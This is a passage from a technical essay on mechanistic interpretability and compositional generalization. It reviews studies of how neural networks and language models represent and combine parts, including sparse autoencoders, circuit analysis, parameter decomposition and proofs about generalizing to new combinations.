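The formula can match a network well even if the network does not build its pairs from shared parts. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an artificial network that had a separate random vector for each pair of letter and position. The formula matched it well because, with enough dimensions, the formula can also fit each pair separately.

They therefore fitted the formula again, leaving out certain pairs, such as the letter C in third position, and tested it on lists that contained them. If a network uses the same vector for C everywhere, the formula can predict the network's representation of C in third position from C in other positions and other letters in third position. It can't do this if the network has an unrelated vector for each pair, because the other pairs then give no information about the missing one.

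The formula could still get some lists right by elimination. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the withheld pairs are A in first position, C in third and D in fourth. The formula can place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three empty positions. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, so a guess is right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which is 50% for two pairs and about 4% for four.

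The formula failed on the artificial network with random vectors, as it should. It did far better than chance on almost all the real networks, including all seven language models, apart from the first layer of some. For several of the small networks, it stayed close to 100% no matter how many pairs the researchers withheld. The two exceptions were a small transformer that rearranges letters by taking them alternately from the two ends of a list, and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. In a preliminary test on sums with two withheld numbers, the formula got 43% right, below the chance level of 50%.

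GPT-OSS may therefore have a separate vector for each digit in each position of these sums. There are so few combinations that it could easily do this. In that case, the edits that changed 3 to 8 would still work, but they would not be evidence of shared parts. The failure could also lie in the analysis, so failure on this test is much less informative than success. On three of the language models, the formula got every example with five withheld pairs wrong until the researchers added a setting that discourages unnecessary dimensions. Accuracy then rose to between 86% and 90%.

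The researchers withheld these pairs from the formula but not from the networks' training. GPT-OSS was almost certainly trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even if the formula was not fitted to any. The test shows that the model represents familiar combinations in a regular way, but not that it would represent a new combination the same way.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain why networks fail on benchmarks such as COGS, which put familiar words in new positions. They give the example of word2vec, an older system that learns one vector for each word. Its vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", is close to its vector for "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. A network could similarly have regular vectors for every combination it was trained on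 and a useless vector for a new one. The combination premise is about new combinations, so these experiments support it much less than they support the mechanism premise.

### Roles that the analyst chose

The formula can match a network only if the researchers guess suitable roles, and even roles that produce a match may not be the ones the network uses. For example, a formula whose roles count positions from both ends would perfectly match a network that counted only from the left, because those roles include all the information the network uses. Other mathematical schemes for binding fillers to roles are special cases of the formula, so a match does not show which scheme the network has learnt.

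A tester can therefore use the formula to confirm a proposed list of parts, but not to show that it is the right list. The researchers could propose good roles because they had written the sentences and sums from templates, and because a short program could do every task. The roles would be much less obvious in a contract or a medical history. An earlier study by Soulos and colleagues successfully used software to search for roles automatically, but with a small recurrent network.

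### Separate weights for separate rules

Lepori and colleagues had earlier examined the weights that determine what a network does, rather than the activations that show what it stores. They tested for structural compositionality, which means that a network carries out the subtasks of a task in separable sets of weights. A network was given four images of simple shapes and had to pick the odd one out. In three of them, one shape was inside another and touching it. The fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by comparing each image with a single template for both.

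After training a network on the combined rule, the researchers froze its weights and trained a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. The mask had to keep as few weights as possible while still detecting whether one shape was inside another. The researchers then tested the kept weights alone and the full network without them. If the network has separate parts for the two rules, the kept weights should be good at spotting an image that breaks the "inside" rule but bad at spotting one that breaks the "touching" rule, and the network without them should show the opposite pattern. If the network uses a single template, removing those weights should damage both abilities equally.

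The second test matters because a large network has so many weights that a mask might select a useful set by luck. The researchers therefore also tried their method on networks with random weights. They used two kinds of image network and a small language model, BERT-Small, which had tasks such as judging whether a sentence's subject and verb were both singular.

Most results suggested that the networks had separate parts, but the separation was seldom complete. In one image network, on the task with "touching" and the number of shapes, the weights for "touching" formed a small separate group, while the weights for number were spread more widely. Three of that network's six results, including both from the task with "inside" and "touching", were no different from those for random weights. Earlier training on ordinary text made the separation more consistent in BERT-Small, but earlier training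 made no clear difference in the image networks.

This is moderate evidence that networks can learn separate parts from a combined task without being trained on the parts first. As with the formula for activations, the researchers had to specify in advance which parts to look for. A separate part is also not necessarily reusable. Lepori and colleagues describe an earlier study by Csordás and colleagues, which also used masks and found that the weights for one portion of SCAN often did not work on another. A tester who finds a separate group of weights for "twice" in "run twice" might therefore learn nothing about "jump twice". Lepori and colleagues leave open how separable weights relate to success on new combinations.

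### Structure and success

Structured representations do not guarantee correct answers. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right, yet the formula reproduced its performance almost exactly. The model represented who was a painter and who was a gambler in an orderly way, but still often drew the wrong conclusion.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, more directly compared models' internal representations with their success on tasks. They tested twelve versions of older open models on phrases that combine an adjective with a noun. In one task, the models had to determine whether adding an adjective changes what follows from a sentence. For example, a runner who set a new record set a record, but police who arrested an alleged thief did not necessarily arrest a thief. In another, the models had to infer that a red car is a red vehicle, but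 not that a small elephant is a small animal. A third, with only 45 examples, tested whether they classified a trenchcoat, but not a turncoat, as a coat.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers to the first two tasks from the models' activations. For the third, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". These measures beat chance in every model and varied little between versions, but the models' own answers varied enormously. On the first task, the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 78.0 out of 100 before it was trained to follow instructions and 18.0 afterwards. Larger models were often no better than smaller ones. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably represent these combinations but do not reliably use them.

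The scores give weaker support for this than they seem to. Five of the twelve versions scored 33.33 on the task with cars and elephants. The score averages F1, a measure of accuracy, across "yes" and "no" answers. If half the right answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.67 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which averages 33.33. The same thing may have happened on the first task, where three models all scored 78.49. If a model gives the same answer to every question, its score doesn't show whether it can combine adjectives and nouns, and the score may change a great deal if further training merely changes which answer it tends to give.

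The evidence from the activations is also weak. A classifier can beat chance by detecting the word "alleged", which usually blocks the inference whatever noun follows it. Dhar and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the models use the information the classifiers found. Researchers could test this with an edit like those on GPT-OSS, replacing "alleged" with "young" in a model's vectors for "the alleged thief was arrested" and checking whether the model now infers that a thief was arrested.

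## Representations that resist being taken apart

McCoy and colleagues could edit single words inside GPT-OSS because they had guessed which parts to look for. Researchers who start without a good guess often fail to divide a network cleanly. Its parts may overlap and interfere with one another, or the list of parts may depend on the analyst's settings. Several incompatible lists may fit the network equally well, and a part's contribution may change with context. These problems weaken the argument from tested parts in different ways, and some may come from the tools rather than the networks.

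### Three features in two dimensions

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. This counts against treating neurons, each of which supplies one number in an activation vector, as a network's parts, though they are the obvious candidates.

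A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. Suppose a network has to store three features in a vector of two numbers. It can space their directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

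The first neuron now responds to all three features, positively to A and negatively to B and C. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each number in the activation vector by the matching number in the feature's vector and adding the products.

| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

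If the network sets negative readings to zero, it reads any single feature perfectly. But when A and B are both present, each reads at half strength, so a later step that requires a reading of at least 0.6 will miss them both. When all three features are present, their vectors cancel out, which gives the same result as when none are present.

Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. Large networks have thousands of dimensions, so most pairs of features can be almost at right angles and interfere much less than in this example. Sharkey and colleagues add that nobody has established whether networks actually use superposition or whether it is just a useful way to describe them.

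Superposition is compatible with the mechanism premise, since A, B and C are real parts that the network uses. It threatens the stability premise, because the reading for A depends on whether B is present. The network would pass tests of each feature alone, then fail on the first pair. New combinations may be especially risky, because training does little to separate features that seldom occur together, and an untested combination may be the first input that contains both.

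### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

The most popular tool for separating overlapping features is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activation vector x, it computes:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line turns x into a list of numbers, f, which is usually much longer than x. These numbers are called latents, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each latent has its own direction, which is a column of the matrix W_dec. The second line multiplies each direction by its latent and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

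‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In the example with 120-degree angles, an autoencoder could find all three directions. Older methods, such as principal component analysis, can find at most one direction per dimension, so they would find at most two here.

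### Larger autoencoders find different features

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many latents the researcher chooses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Bricken and colleagues. A small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A larger autoencoder had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text, an effect called feature splitting.

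Chanin and colleagues described a related fault, feature absorption, in which a general latent unexpectedly fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words that begin with S might not activate on "short", because a separate latent for "short" already encodes its first letter. A tester who relied on the general latent would wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the S.

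Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders of any size find canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. In the autoencoder with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents like these usually improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so its set of features must have been incomplete.

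Larger autoencoders have the opposite problem of combining features that should be separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents and use two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and use only one. The penalty on active latents favours the set of nine, although it contains no new information.

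To look for such joined features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a first, which had 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder approximated each direction using about four of its 2,304 latents. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model shown only descriptions of the pieces picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain information that its pieces miss.

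This makes autoencoders a poor guide to the mechanism premise. If an autoencoder has a latent for blue squares, the network may have a single part for blue squares, or it may combine separate parts for "blue" and "square" that the autoencoder has joined. The latent doesn't show which is true, and only the first would be a problem for a tester who has tested colours and shapes separately.

### What the features leave out

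Autoencoders also leave part of each activation vector unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict much of the unexplained part from the original activations, so it is not all random noise, which would matter less. The list of features might therefore omit a part that a new task depends on.

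Some features also span more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week form a circle in GPT-2's activations. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so a network could find the day two days after Saturday by rotating about 103 degrees. Seven separate latents would identify the days but leave out the order this calculation depends on, so a tester needs to know about the circle.

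### One neuron with two descriptions

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 when two inputs are both off, 1 when only one is on, and 2 when both are on. Every activation fits both the description that the neuron computes "or" and the description that it computes "and", depending on the threshold for "yes". An analyst who sets the threshold at 0.5 will say that it computes "or", and one who sets it at 1.5 will say that it computes "and".

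Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted all such descriptions of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every circuit, meaning every smaller network left after deleting some neurons and connections, and found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent ways to label its neurons with logical operations, giving over 45,000 explanations of the same network.

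Méloux and colleagues also started with two step-by-step procedures for computing "exclusive or" and looked for places in the network where each might be happening. To check a place, they copied its activations from one run of the network into another and compared the new output with the output expected from the procedure. They found 159 places that passed every check, including some for each procedure.

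As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (labelled circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number, which suggests that learning more tasks leaves a network less capacity for alternatives. But a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

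Studies of language models have since reached different conclusions about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The resulting circuits differed in structure but did the same job, so it would not matter much which one a tester examined. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different but defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer but less common when it was confident.

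The mechanism premise can still be true when many descriptions fit the network, because the network may well use the same parts in the test and in the new task. But a tester who can't tell which description is right can't check whether it does.

### Maps that can find any procedure

Researchers often confirm a part by swapping it, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas and California. If the part is spread over many neurons, they first need a map that converts the activations into new coordinates that isolate the part. They usually train this map to make the swaps work.

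Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such swaps show nothing if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under five assumptions, for any network and any procedure for the task it performs, some map will make the network appear to follow that procedure. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still determine the input and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations, carry out the procedure itself, and choose activations that produce the required output.

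The researchers tested this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The procedure checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses the right name. With complicated maps, swaps worked 100% of the time even in language models whose weights were still random. Those models could not do the task, so they cannot have been following the procedure.

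The proof guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The random models show that researchers can learn one in practice, at least for this task. Linear maps, which can only mix the coordinates in fixed proportions, came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, which made them seem much safer.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. They looked for a part that makes the verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". English has no such rule, and a competent model does not follow it. Yet they found a linear map for a billion-weight model in which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb towards the plural.

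A made-up example with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the verb is singular if the second number is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1), so both take singular verbs. A linear map can define a variable whose value is the first number, but changing that variable changes both numbers. Changing it from −1 to 1 turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1) and makes the verb plural, because the map has connected two directions that the model itself keeps separate.

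In an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the same researchers found a more plausible false part, which seemed to carry the one in two-digit addition. The model correctly gives 91 for 27 + 64, which requires a carry. If the part's activity is replaced with its activity from 18 + 11, which requires no carry, the model should give 81, and swaps of this kind worked well. But deleting the two dimensions that contained the supposed part lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model had hardly been using them, so a tester who relied on the swaps would have approved a part that it does not need.

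McCoy and colleagues' edits are less open to this objection, because they fitted their formula to match the model's vectors, not to make edits succeed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that perfect agreement between a network and a procedure under every matching change need not show where in the network each step takes place.

### When other components compensate

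Deleting a component may not reveal whether a network uses it, because other components may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled single attention layers in a language model with seven billion weights while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the right answer than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for the loss of individual attention heads on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied a lot.

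A small drop in accuracy after a deletion can therefore mean either that the part did little or that something else replaced it. The paper on the Llama experiment acknowledges that this leaves some doubt about its carrying part. The conclusion can also depend on the method of deletion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from another input.

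Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation of compensation. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then varied the strength of the signal from these neurons, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed). A later component's contribution to the right answer closely followed a straight line:

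E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. With the normal signal, the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the right answer. Without the signal, it contributes 1, which supports the right answer. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like compensation for the missing signal.

Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 responded in this way, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at three strengths and predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. This is good evidence for a fixed rule, although they tested only one kind of task in these models and chose the components for their connection with words about truth. The rule also stopped working when they pushed the signal well past full reversal.

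Compensation is a problem for the stability premise because a later part may behave differently when an earlier one fails. If a tester has tried the later part only while the earlier one was working, the results do not cover this case. But if the later part's response follows a known linear relationship, the tester can measure that relationship and allow for it.

### Parts that depend on their context

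"Good" can have the same meaning in "good knife" and "good person" if it is a function that takes a kind of thing and returns the standard for judging it. For "knife", that standard is cutting well. The function is the same in every phrase, so the stability premise holds. But the coverage premise is now in doubt, because a tester who has tried the function only on tools does not know whether it returns the right standard for people.

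This solution doesn't work for idioms such as "kick the bucket", which a speaker has to learn as a unit. Networks can also treat a familiar combination as a unit, as Llama seemed to do with the birth years of films' directors. When they do, the mechanism premise is false.

Readers can identify the parts of a sentence even when it makes no sense. In "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", they can pick out the words and say which are nouns. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a neural network. The parts could be neurons, attention heads, layers, directions or groups of weights, and the principle of compositionality does not determine which. Until someone specifies them, the claim that a network's behaviour is built from its parts has no definite content, so no experiment can refute it.

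Even knowing everything a network does would not show whether its behaviour is built from reliable parts, because networks that behave identically can be organised differently inside. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw the same picture by giving a colour for each position. Some had evolved in an open-ended search, and others had learned the picture through ordinary training. The evolved networks were much better organised inside. The trained ones broke up information that belonged together and mixed unrelated information, which Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation.

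Two networks could draw the same symmetrical face, one by computing one eye and mirroring it, the other by computing each eye separately. Changing the shape of the left eye would then change the right eye in the first network but not in the second. In a fractured network, like the second, what a tester regards as one skill may be several, each covering some of the cases, so that success in one case is no evidence about another. The networks in this comparison were tiny and each drew a single picture, so it shows that networks with the same output can differ in this way, but not how fractured large language models are.

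### Faults in the tools

Failing to find parts in a network is weak evidence that it has none. For example, McCoy and colleagues' test with withheld pairs failed completely on three language models until they added one setting to the analysis.

In a similar example from Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, but autoencoders trained on chats had one. A missing latent may therefore mean only that the researchers trained the autoencoder on the wrong text. It may also mean that the model does not divide up the subject the way people do, and the autoencoder correctly reflects this.

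A more basic criticism is that autoencoders look for parts in a network's activations rather than in its weights, where the mechanisms are. Activations are the inputs and outputs of those mechanisms. Two different groups of weights can produce the same feature in the activations, as when a small network looks up Hay's birthplace separately in its lower and upper layers.

### Dividing the weights instead

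Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simple components, each consisting of two vectors, v and u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes v as what the component reads and u as what it writes. The component multiplies each number in the input by the matching number in v, adds the products, and multiplies u by the total. If v is (3, 1) and u is (1, 2), the input (1, 0) gives a total of 3 and an output of (3, 6). The input (1, −3) gives a total of 0 and an output of (0, 0). The sum of all the components' outputs approximates the output of the original weights.

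Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a version of this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They trained the components to add up to the original weights and to be as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one token. Removing the unneeded components, wholly or partly and in any combination, also had to leave the model's output unchanged. During training, an opposing algorithm searched for the removals that would change the output most.

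This last requirement rules out some false descriptions. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unnecessary under a weaker test. Removing only one changes the output, so both count as necessary under Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

The same requirement should prevent feature splitting. If the method divided one real component into many specialised copies, switching on the supposedly unneeded copies would distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by giving the method between half and four times the original number of components. It used 6,500 to 7,000 every time. Comparable activation-based methods used almost all the features they were given, however many.

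In the main experiment, the method used about 10,000 components, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Many had recognisable functions. One pair made the model attend to the most recent tokens. This pair worked across several attention heads, so an analyst examining each head separately would have found only pieces of it.

The decomposition is still far from exact. With all its components switched on, it predicted text almost as well as the original model, but with only the components it marked as needed, its predictions were about as good as the original model's had been 8 to 12% of the way through training. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.8 after the opposing algorithm had searched for harmful combinations for 20 steps, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not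 survive every such attack, but this result means that some supposedly unneeded components can still make the predictions much worse in certain combinations.

The method also requires a lot of computation for large models. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce this by separating only the components that matter for chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. They extracted the part of a small model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation needed for a full decomposition. In a twelve-layer model, they removed or rewired memorised passages with negligible effects on its behaviour on other inputs. This supports the stability premise for the rest of the model, but a memorised passage is probably much easier to separate out than a general skill.

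If such methods become accurate on large models, testers will be able to check the mechanism premise directly. They could list the components a model needs to add 100 and those it needs to double a number, then compare the two lists. If the new behaviour needs different components, the earlier tests did not cover them.

### Approximate parts

A decomposition may be useful even if it isn't exact or unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, so an engineer can use either.

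Rival descriptions of a network can be harmful when they agree on every input tested so far but disagree about new ones. Suppose a new part is connected to the neuron that one analyst labels "or" and another labels "and". The new part will receive "or" if it responds to any activation above 0.5, and "and" if it responds only above 1.5. A tester who certified the neuron under one label could be wrong about half of such combinations, even though the label fitted all the earlier evidence. The labels predict different responses when only one of the two inputs is on, so the tester can check that case next.

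## When familiar parts guarantee correct new combinations

A proof can sometimes show that the answers for the tested combinations leave only one possible answer for each untested one, which rules out rival predictions about new inputs. Such a proof would establish the combination premise. But it always has to assume something about how the parts combine, and a tester must then check whether the network meets that assumption.

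### Three answers that fix a fourth

Suppose a task has two parts. The first can be a1 or a2, the second can be b1 or b2, and the answers for three of the four combinations are known.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 | 5 |
| a2 | 7 | ? |

If each answer is the sum of a value for the first part and a value for the second, the missing answer must be 9. Changing b1 to b2 adds 2 when the first part is a1, so it must also add 2 when the first part is a2. If each answer is the product of the two values, the missing one is 7 × 5/3, or about 11.7. If a pair can have its own value, as an idiom has its own meaning, the missing answer could be anything. All three rules fit the known answers perfectly, so we cannot tell from them which rule is right.

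Even when the parts add up, seeing every part is not enough to predict every combination. If the only known answers are 3 for (a1, b1) and 9 for (a2, b2), the other two must total 12, but they could be 5 and 7 or 2 and 10. Additivity still greatly reduces the testing needed if the tested combinations are well chosen. If each of the two parts has ten versions, 19 answers can determine the other 81.

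### Drawing two shapes

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a result that covers many other ways of combining parts. They consider any process of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

In their main example, z₁ and z₂ each give the position, shape, size and colour of a small figure. The functions φ₁ and φ₂ draw the two figures on separate canvases, and C lays one canvas over the other. The stability premise is built in, because φ₁ depends only on z₁ and so draws the first figure the same way whatever the second is.

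The theorem says that a model that reproduces every training picture exactly will also get every new combination right, if it meets these conditions:

- The model joins its parts by the same rule C as the real process.
- The training pictures include every version of each figure that the new combinations use.
- Each figure appears in enough different combinations to reveal it completely. If one figure always hides part of another, the model cannot learn the hidden part.
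- The functions are smooth, and the model's parts match the real ones in at least one training case.

To test this, the researchers compared a network that draws the two figures separately and overlays them with one that draws the whole picture at once. They scored the pictures with R², which is 1 if the pictures are perfect and 0 if they are no better than drawing the average picture every time.

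| Training pictures | Network | Score on similar pictures | Score on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Whole picture at once | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Mostly one figure varied at a time | Whole picture at once | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Mostly one figure varied at a time | Separate figures | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| The same, with some positions missing | Separate figures | 0.954 | 0.895 |

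The first row shows that the whole-picture network was capable of the task. After training on pictures in which mostly one figure varied, it did almost as well as the other network on pictures like those, but it failed on new combinations. An ordinary test, which uses pictures similar to the training ones, would hardly have distinguished the two networks. In the last row, the errors were concentrated in the positions missing from training, so the average of 0.895 is a poor guide to performance on any particular picture.

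A network that used transparency to overlay the figures broke the condition about hidden parts but still scored 0.979 on all combinations. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

The hardest condition for a tester to establish is that the model uses the right rule C. Engineers who build the overlay into a network know it is there, but in language, as Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge, the rule is unknown and the network has to learn it. Their theorem also requires a perfect fit to the training data and gives no bound for a network that makes small errors, so it does not provide the error rate the coverage premise needs. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* proves guarantees for standard designs, including transformers, but assumes the design can represent the correct function exactly. Nobody knows whether that is true of a task such as judging whether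 a contract is fair.

### Recognising the shapes as well

The theorem about drawing assumes that the model is given a correct description of each figure. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*. Their networks have an encoder, which must turn a picture into one vector per object, and a decoder, which redraws the picture from those vectors.

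They proved that if the network has learnt to separate the objects in its training pictures, and the decoder draws each object separately and adds up the results, the decoder will also draw new combinations correctly. The encoder may still fail, because it has not been trained on pictures of those combinations. To fix this, they swap object vectors between two training pictures, have the decoder draw the result, and train the encoder to recover the vectors from the new picture.

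They tried these changes on Slot Attention, an existing network that represents objects separately. Every version scored 0.99 when redrawing familiar combinations. On new ones, the original scored 0.71 and the version with an additive decoder scored 0.72. Training the encoder on swapped objects raised the score to 0.79, and removing a random step from the encoder raised it to 0.92. The guarantee for the decoder therefore helped little until the encoder produced the right vectors. The proof also assumes that objects do not interact in the picture, so it doesn't apply if one object hides another or casts a shadow on it.

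### Learners that can only add

These networks have the rule for combining parts built in. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) studied what happens without such a rule. They analysed kernel models, which approximate some very wide neural networks and predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as it is to a blue circle.

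For inputs with two parts, they proved that such a model always computes

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term is a value for the specific pair, available only if that pair occurred in training. The model can therefore learn any training answers, but for a new pair it can only add up the parts' separate values, even if the task is to multiply.

This rules out some simple reasoning. Suppose A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the model must judge whether two items belong together. The pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all new. An additive model's scores for A–C and D–F must have the same total as its scores for A–F and D–C, because both totals contain the same four values. Correct answers require high scores for A–C and D–F and low scores for the other two, so the model cannot get all four right. A person who knew that A matches B and B matches C could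 easily infer that A matches C.

Even when the task really is to add, the training data can lead the model astray. Suppose symbols stand for the numbers from −4 to 4, and the training data contain every pair that includes a 0. The model learns all these sums, but its answers for new pairs are too small by a constant factor:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is how many of the numbers appear in training with every other number, which is 1 in this case. S is how strongly the model represents each single part. S is 0.5 if the model represents only single parts, and lower if the model also represents specific pairs. If S is 0.4, m is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so the model gives 4 for 2 + 4 instead of 6. In training, the model attributed a third of each answer to the specific pair, and it has learned no such value for a new pair. If p is 4, with S still at 0.4, m rises to 0.89. Lippl and Stachenfeld call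 this effect a memorisation leak.

The other failure they describe is a shortcut. Suppose a cue tells the model whether an object's colour or its shape decides the answer, and each colour and shape means either yes or no. Training leaves out every object whose colour means no and whose shape means yes. The model can then get two thirds of the training cases right by answering "yes" whenever the cue is colour and "no" whenever it is shape, and it can memorise the rest. This shortcut is always wrong on the objects left out of training.

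Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in three kinds of deep image network. The networks gave sums for new pairs that were too close to zero, and they did worse than chance on the left-out objects in the task with the cue. When training left out fewer of these objects, they did better than chance. This is good evidence that the theory applies beyond kernel models, at least qualitatively, but it gives no bound on a deep network's errors, and the researchers did not test language models.

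### Where pattern matching stops

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models' errors on simple problems were incidental or signs of a deeper limitation. They concluded that transformers match pieces of a multi-step problem to pieces they have seen before, without necessarily learning a general method. They reported that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. That score is now of historical interest, but the idea of pattern matching is still current.

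Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) object in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* that researchers usually diagnosed pattern matching only after a model had failed. They define it using fragments that can replace one another without changing the answer, which lets them predict failures in advance.

Suppose the task is to add the first two numbers and multiply the result by the third. The inputs (2, 5, 10) and (3, 4, 10) both give 70, which is evidence that "2, 5" and "3, 4" are interchangeable. A learner that has seen (2, 5, 6) give 42 can infer that (3, 4, 6) also gives 42, without knowing any arithmetic. Chang and colleagues define the reach of pattern matching as the set of inputs that such swaps can connect to a training example. Anyone with the training data can calculate this set before testing the model.

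The researchers trained small transformers on random lookup tables, which have no arithmetic or other regularities to exploit. With 50 symbols, accuracy stayed at chance (2%) on inputs that could not be reached from the training examples by swapping fragments that had given the same answer in the same context. On inputs that could be reached this way, the network did better the more often it had seen the two fragments give the same answer in the same context. With 5,000 training examples, at least one such match put every new combination of familiar steps within reach, but the network needed about 20,000 examples to get almost all of them right.

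The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of symbols, n. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind needs roughly n^c examples for a two-step task, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k and k is the number of shared contexts it needs before it treats two fragments as interchangeable. In their experiments, c was 2.26 for two steps, so doubling n multiplied the required data by about 4.8. For three steps, c was 2.58 and the factor was 6. Networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights gave similar results, so a larger model would not have helped much.

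### When one number matters twice

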